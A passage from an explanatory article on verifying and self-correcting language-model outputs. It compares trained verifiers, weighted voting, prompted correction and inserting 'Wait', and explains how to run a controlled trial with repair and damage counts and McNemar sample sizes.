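The results were different on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. It changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and, by subtraction, only 1.8% from wrong to right. A vote over five attempts raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as one attempt. Dip and colleagues tested only one model, so the token limits in the table won't suit every model. Their advice to tune the first attempt before adding a second pass applies more widely.

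### Adding a trained verifier

When a model has produced several solutions, a verifier can help choose between them. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminative verifier, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a solution and outputs a single score. A generative verifier instead writes out its reasoning about each solution before giving a verdict.

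The scores can be combined with a vote. If solution i ends in the answer a_i and has the score r_i, the weighted vote chooses the answer with the largest total:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ r_i over all solutions with a_i = a

Suppose three solutions give 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. A plain vote results in 12, but the weighted vote results in 15, by 1.7 to 0.7.

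Montgomery and colleagues sampled solutions from a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All rows after the first choose among 32 solutions.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest verifier score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

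The plain vote accounts for most of the improvement, adding between 5 and 16 points. The verifier's scores add another 0.5 to 2.2 points. Without the vote, the scores do worse than the plain vote on all three mathematics tests, because a large set of solutions often includes a wrong one with a high score.

The verifier needs little computation. Scoring 32 solutions took about 2% of the computation needed to write them, and 1.66 seconds compared with 1,434 seconds for writing. A generative verifier that checked each solution once needed over 50% more computation than writing the solutions did. With two checks per solution, it outperformed the first verifier on AIME 2025 at budgets above about 22.5 minutes per problem. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that another generative verifier needed 8 times the computation of a plain vote to match its accuracy, and 128 times to improve on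 the vote's best result by 3.8%.

An operator with enough compute for only one answer gets little from these results, since the 2% overhead is small only relative to the compute needed to generate 32 solutions. Training the verifier also takes many labelled examples. Montgomery and colleagues trained theirs on groups of solutions to 11,420 mathematics problems, though it also helped on the science questions in GPQA.

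### Prompted correction and plain step-by-step reasoning

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares correction methods with two baselines, an ordinary prompt and one that asks the model to reason step by step. It uses about 100 questions from each of seven datasets.

The averages that Tie and colleagues report over several models only partly support their abstract's claim that step-by-step prompting is competitive in accuracy and efficiency. Compared with the ordinary prompt, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 5.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on HotpotQA, but lowered it on the other five datasets, including a drop of 12.6 points on programming. Its mean accuracy over all seven was 66.1%, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary prompt.

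A separate comparison of accuracy and token use on 150 mathematics problems is more favourable to correction. Step-by-step prompting scored 69.5% with 1,804 tokens. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft, scored 75.0% with 2,019 tokens, a gain of only about eight problems.

The largest gains in CorrectBench are on GPQA, where one correction method raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept that format, the below-chance starting score suggests a problem with the first prompt or the extraction of answers, and the second pass may have fixed that problem rather than the reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair when the first answer isn't the best the system could have produced.

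CorrectBench also reports repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets. Chain-of-Verification repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which searches the web, repaired 47.1% and damaged 4.5%. By the break-even formula, Chain-of-Verification raises accuracy only if more than about 16% of the initial answers are wrong, and RARR only if more than about 9% are. If those rates carried over to a task where the model is right 95% of the time, both methods would lower accuracy.

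For models that also read images, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) found that step-by-step prompting brought most of the benefit on a logic test. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 40.9% when it answered directly and 57.6% when it reasoned step by step. Refining that answer in a second pass added 1.1 points and roughly doubled the running time. On questions about everyday photographs, the second pass lowered the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 67.6% with step-by-step reasoning to 49.7%.

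### Three questions for choosing

The operator should first ask whether a program can check the result. If so, the operator should run that check on every output and return any failure to the model. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback of this kind. Even if the model can't use the feedback, the check still blocks the bad output. Inserting "Wait" before the check may save a retry, but the check is still necessary.

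If no program can check the result, the choice depends mainly on how much harm a missed error could do. For a draft that a person will read and edit, a safeguard that uses little compute and improves the average answer may be enough. For a payment, a database deletion or advice about a drug dose, the operator needs a review in a fresh context, which removes the main source of self-attribution bias, and a person's approval before any irreversible action. Dip and colleagues also warn that selective verification doesn't replace domain-specific validation in high-stakes uses.

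If the model already reasons at length, the operator should first check how many replies reach the token limit and raise the limit if many do. If the replies finish normally but are still wrong, generating several answers and taking a vote is a better use of tokens than forcing more reasoning. If the model usually answers at once, the operator can turn on its reasoning mode or ask it to show its working before it answers. "Wait" is worth testing when neither is practical, for example because replies have to be fast.

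### When a pause is enough

Adding a single "Wait" is reasonable when the operator can write in the model's turn, the model is ordinary, errors do little harm, and a test on the same task has shown that it corrects more answers than it spoils. It usually adds only a short continuation.

Inserting "Wait" can't serve as the check in a process that requires one, because a check ends in a decision to accept or reject, and "Wait" only produces more text. If the model leaves a wrong answer unchanged, the operator has no rejection to act on. For example, if a company requires someone to review generated code before release, inserting "Wait" doesn't meet that requirement, even if the model writes that it has verified the code.

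### A trial on the task's own outputs

An operator can't predict from the results above how "Wait" will perform on a particular task, but can find out by testing it on outputs the model has actually produced for that task. The sample should be random, so that it contains right and wrong answers in their usual proportions. Before the trial, the operator needs to establish which outputs are right, using known answers, program tests or expert labels.

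Each output then goes through five arms.

| Arm | What happens to the output | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No insertion | The original answer stands | Starting accuracy |
| Neutral filler | The model continues after "Next," | Effect of continuing |
| "Wait" | The model continues after "Wait" | Effect of the word, compared with the filler |
| Longer budget | The model makes a new first attempt with more room to reason | Whether the tokens do more at the start |
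| Fresh context | The model sees the task and answer in a user's message and keeps or replaces the answer | Effect of a separate review |

The filler arm is necessary because even meaningless text can change answers. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a string of dots between the question and the answer raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a letter puzzle from 61% to 70%. On another task, counting upwards changed 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right. The reported p-value implies that about 85 changed from right to wrong, which a trial that counted only corrections would have missed.

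Testing only one filler may not be enough. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) replaced the final sentence of worked solutions with three different neutral sentences, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 75%. If two fillers give different results in the trial, the operator should compare "Wait" with the better one.

For the longer budget, the operator should match the number of tokens the model actually uses, because a token limit only sets a maximum. A review in a fresh context usually uses more tokens than "Wait", since the model has to read the task and answer again. The operator should therefore report the review's token use next to its accuracy.

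*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) shows why a trial needs such controls. İşcan gave small code models four more attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks and fixed the rules of the comparison in advance. The models passed the public tests on 10 tasks when the prompt included information about earlier errors, and on 12 when it had the same form without that information. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may make better use of the information.

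### Counting and scoring the changes

The operator should count repaired and damaged answers separately in every arm of the test, because the two may not matter equally. If "Wait" repairs 35 answers and damages 15, it is worthwhile only if the harm from a damaged answer is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a repaired one.

If a model judges the answers, people need to audit its verdicts, because even judges that agree can be wrong. Tsui compared three judges from different companies on 238 samples, and all three agreed on 95.0% of them. That is good agreement, but the remaining 5% may be larger than the effect an operator is looking for.

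The audit is manageable because only items whose correctness changes affect the comparison. A trial of 1,000 items may have about 50 of these, few enough for a person to read them all. The person should also read a random sample of the other items to find changes the judge missed. They shouldn't know which arm an answer came from.

### How many items the trial needs

Let R be the share of all items that "Wait" repairs and D the share that it damages. These are shares of all items, so with an error rate of 10%, repairing 35% of the wrong answers gives R = 3.5%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, looks only at the items that changed. The approximate number of items it needs is:

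n = [1.96 × √(R + D) + 0.84 × √(R + D − (R − D)²)]² ÷ (R − D)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With R = 3.5% and D = 1.5%, the sum R + D is 0.05 and the difference R − D is 0.02:

n = [1.96 × 0.2236 + 0.84 × 0.2227]² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 980

In a trial of that size, the operator would expect about 34 repairs and 15 damaged answers. The test statistic would be (34 − 15)² ÷ (34 + 15), or 7.4, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

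Running each output through both arms takes far fewer items than comparing two separate groups of outputs, which would need about 3,200 items per group to detect the same rise from 90% to 92% accuracy.

| Repaired (share of all items) | Damaged (share of all items) | Net gain (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 350 |
| 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.0 | 980 |
| 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 | 4,710 |
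| 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 3,450 |

The last row is closer to what Tsui's results on models' own errors suggest, since repairing 8% of the wrong answers at a 10% error rate gives R = 0.8%. A trial with 200 items can't detect an effect that small, so finding no difference in such a trial wouldn't show that "Wait" is useless or harmless.

These numbers are for one comparison, which the operator should choose before the trial. Testing four comparisons, with the threshold tightened to match, would raise the 980 to about 1,390. The longer-budget arm may also need more items, because a new attempt can change an answer by chance. Running the first attempt twice with the original limit shows how often that happens.

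### Signs of a misleading result

A trial that includes only wrong answers can't show whether "Wait" makes a model change right answers to wrong ones. Tsui reports that "Wait" raised average accuracy by 156%, which is possible only because every item in the benchmark starts with an error. If a model is normally right 90% of the time, its accuracy can rise by at most 11%, from 90% to 100%.

Another warning sign is counting revision words as corrections. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability that reasoning models assigned to the answer as they wrote, and looked at where "wait" appeared. It often appeared after the probability had already jumped, in phrases such as "Wait, but let me double-check". A model can write many of these phrases without changing any answers.

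Unequal token budgets can make any second pass look effective, as in SEVRA's comparison with the lower limit. Unequal numbers of attempts can do the same. İşcan withdrew an apparent gain of 6 percentage points after a comparison with equal numbers of attempts showed no effect. To judge a gain, readers therefore need the average tokens and attempts in each arm, and the share of first answers that the limit cut off. If a report gives only accuracy before and after "Wait", the gain may come from the extra tokens alone.
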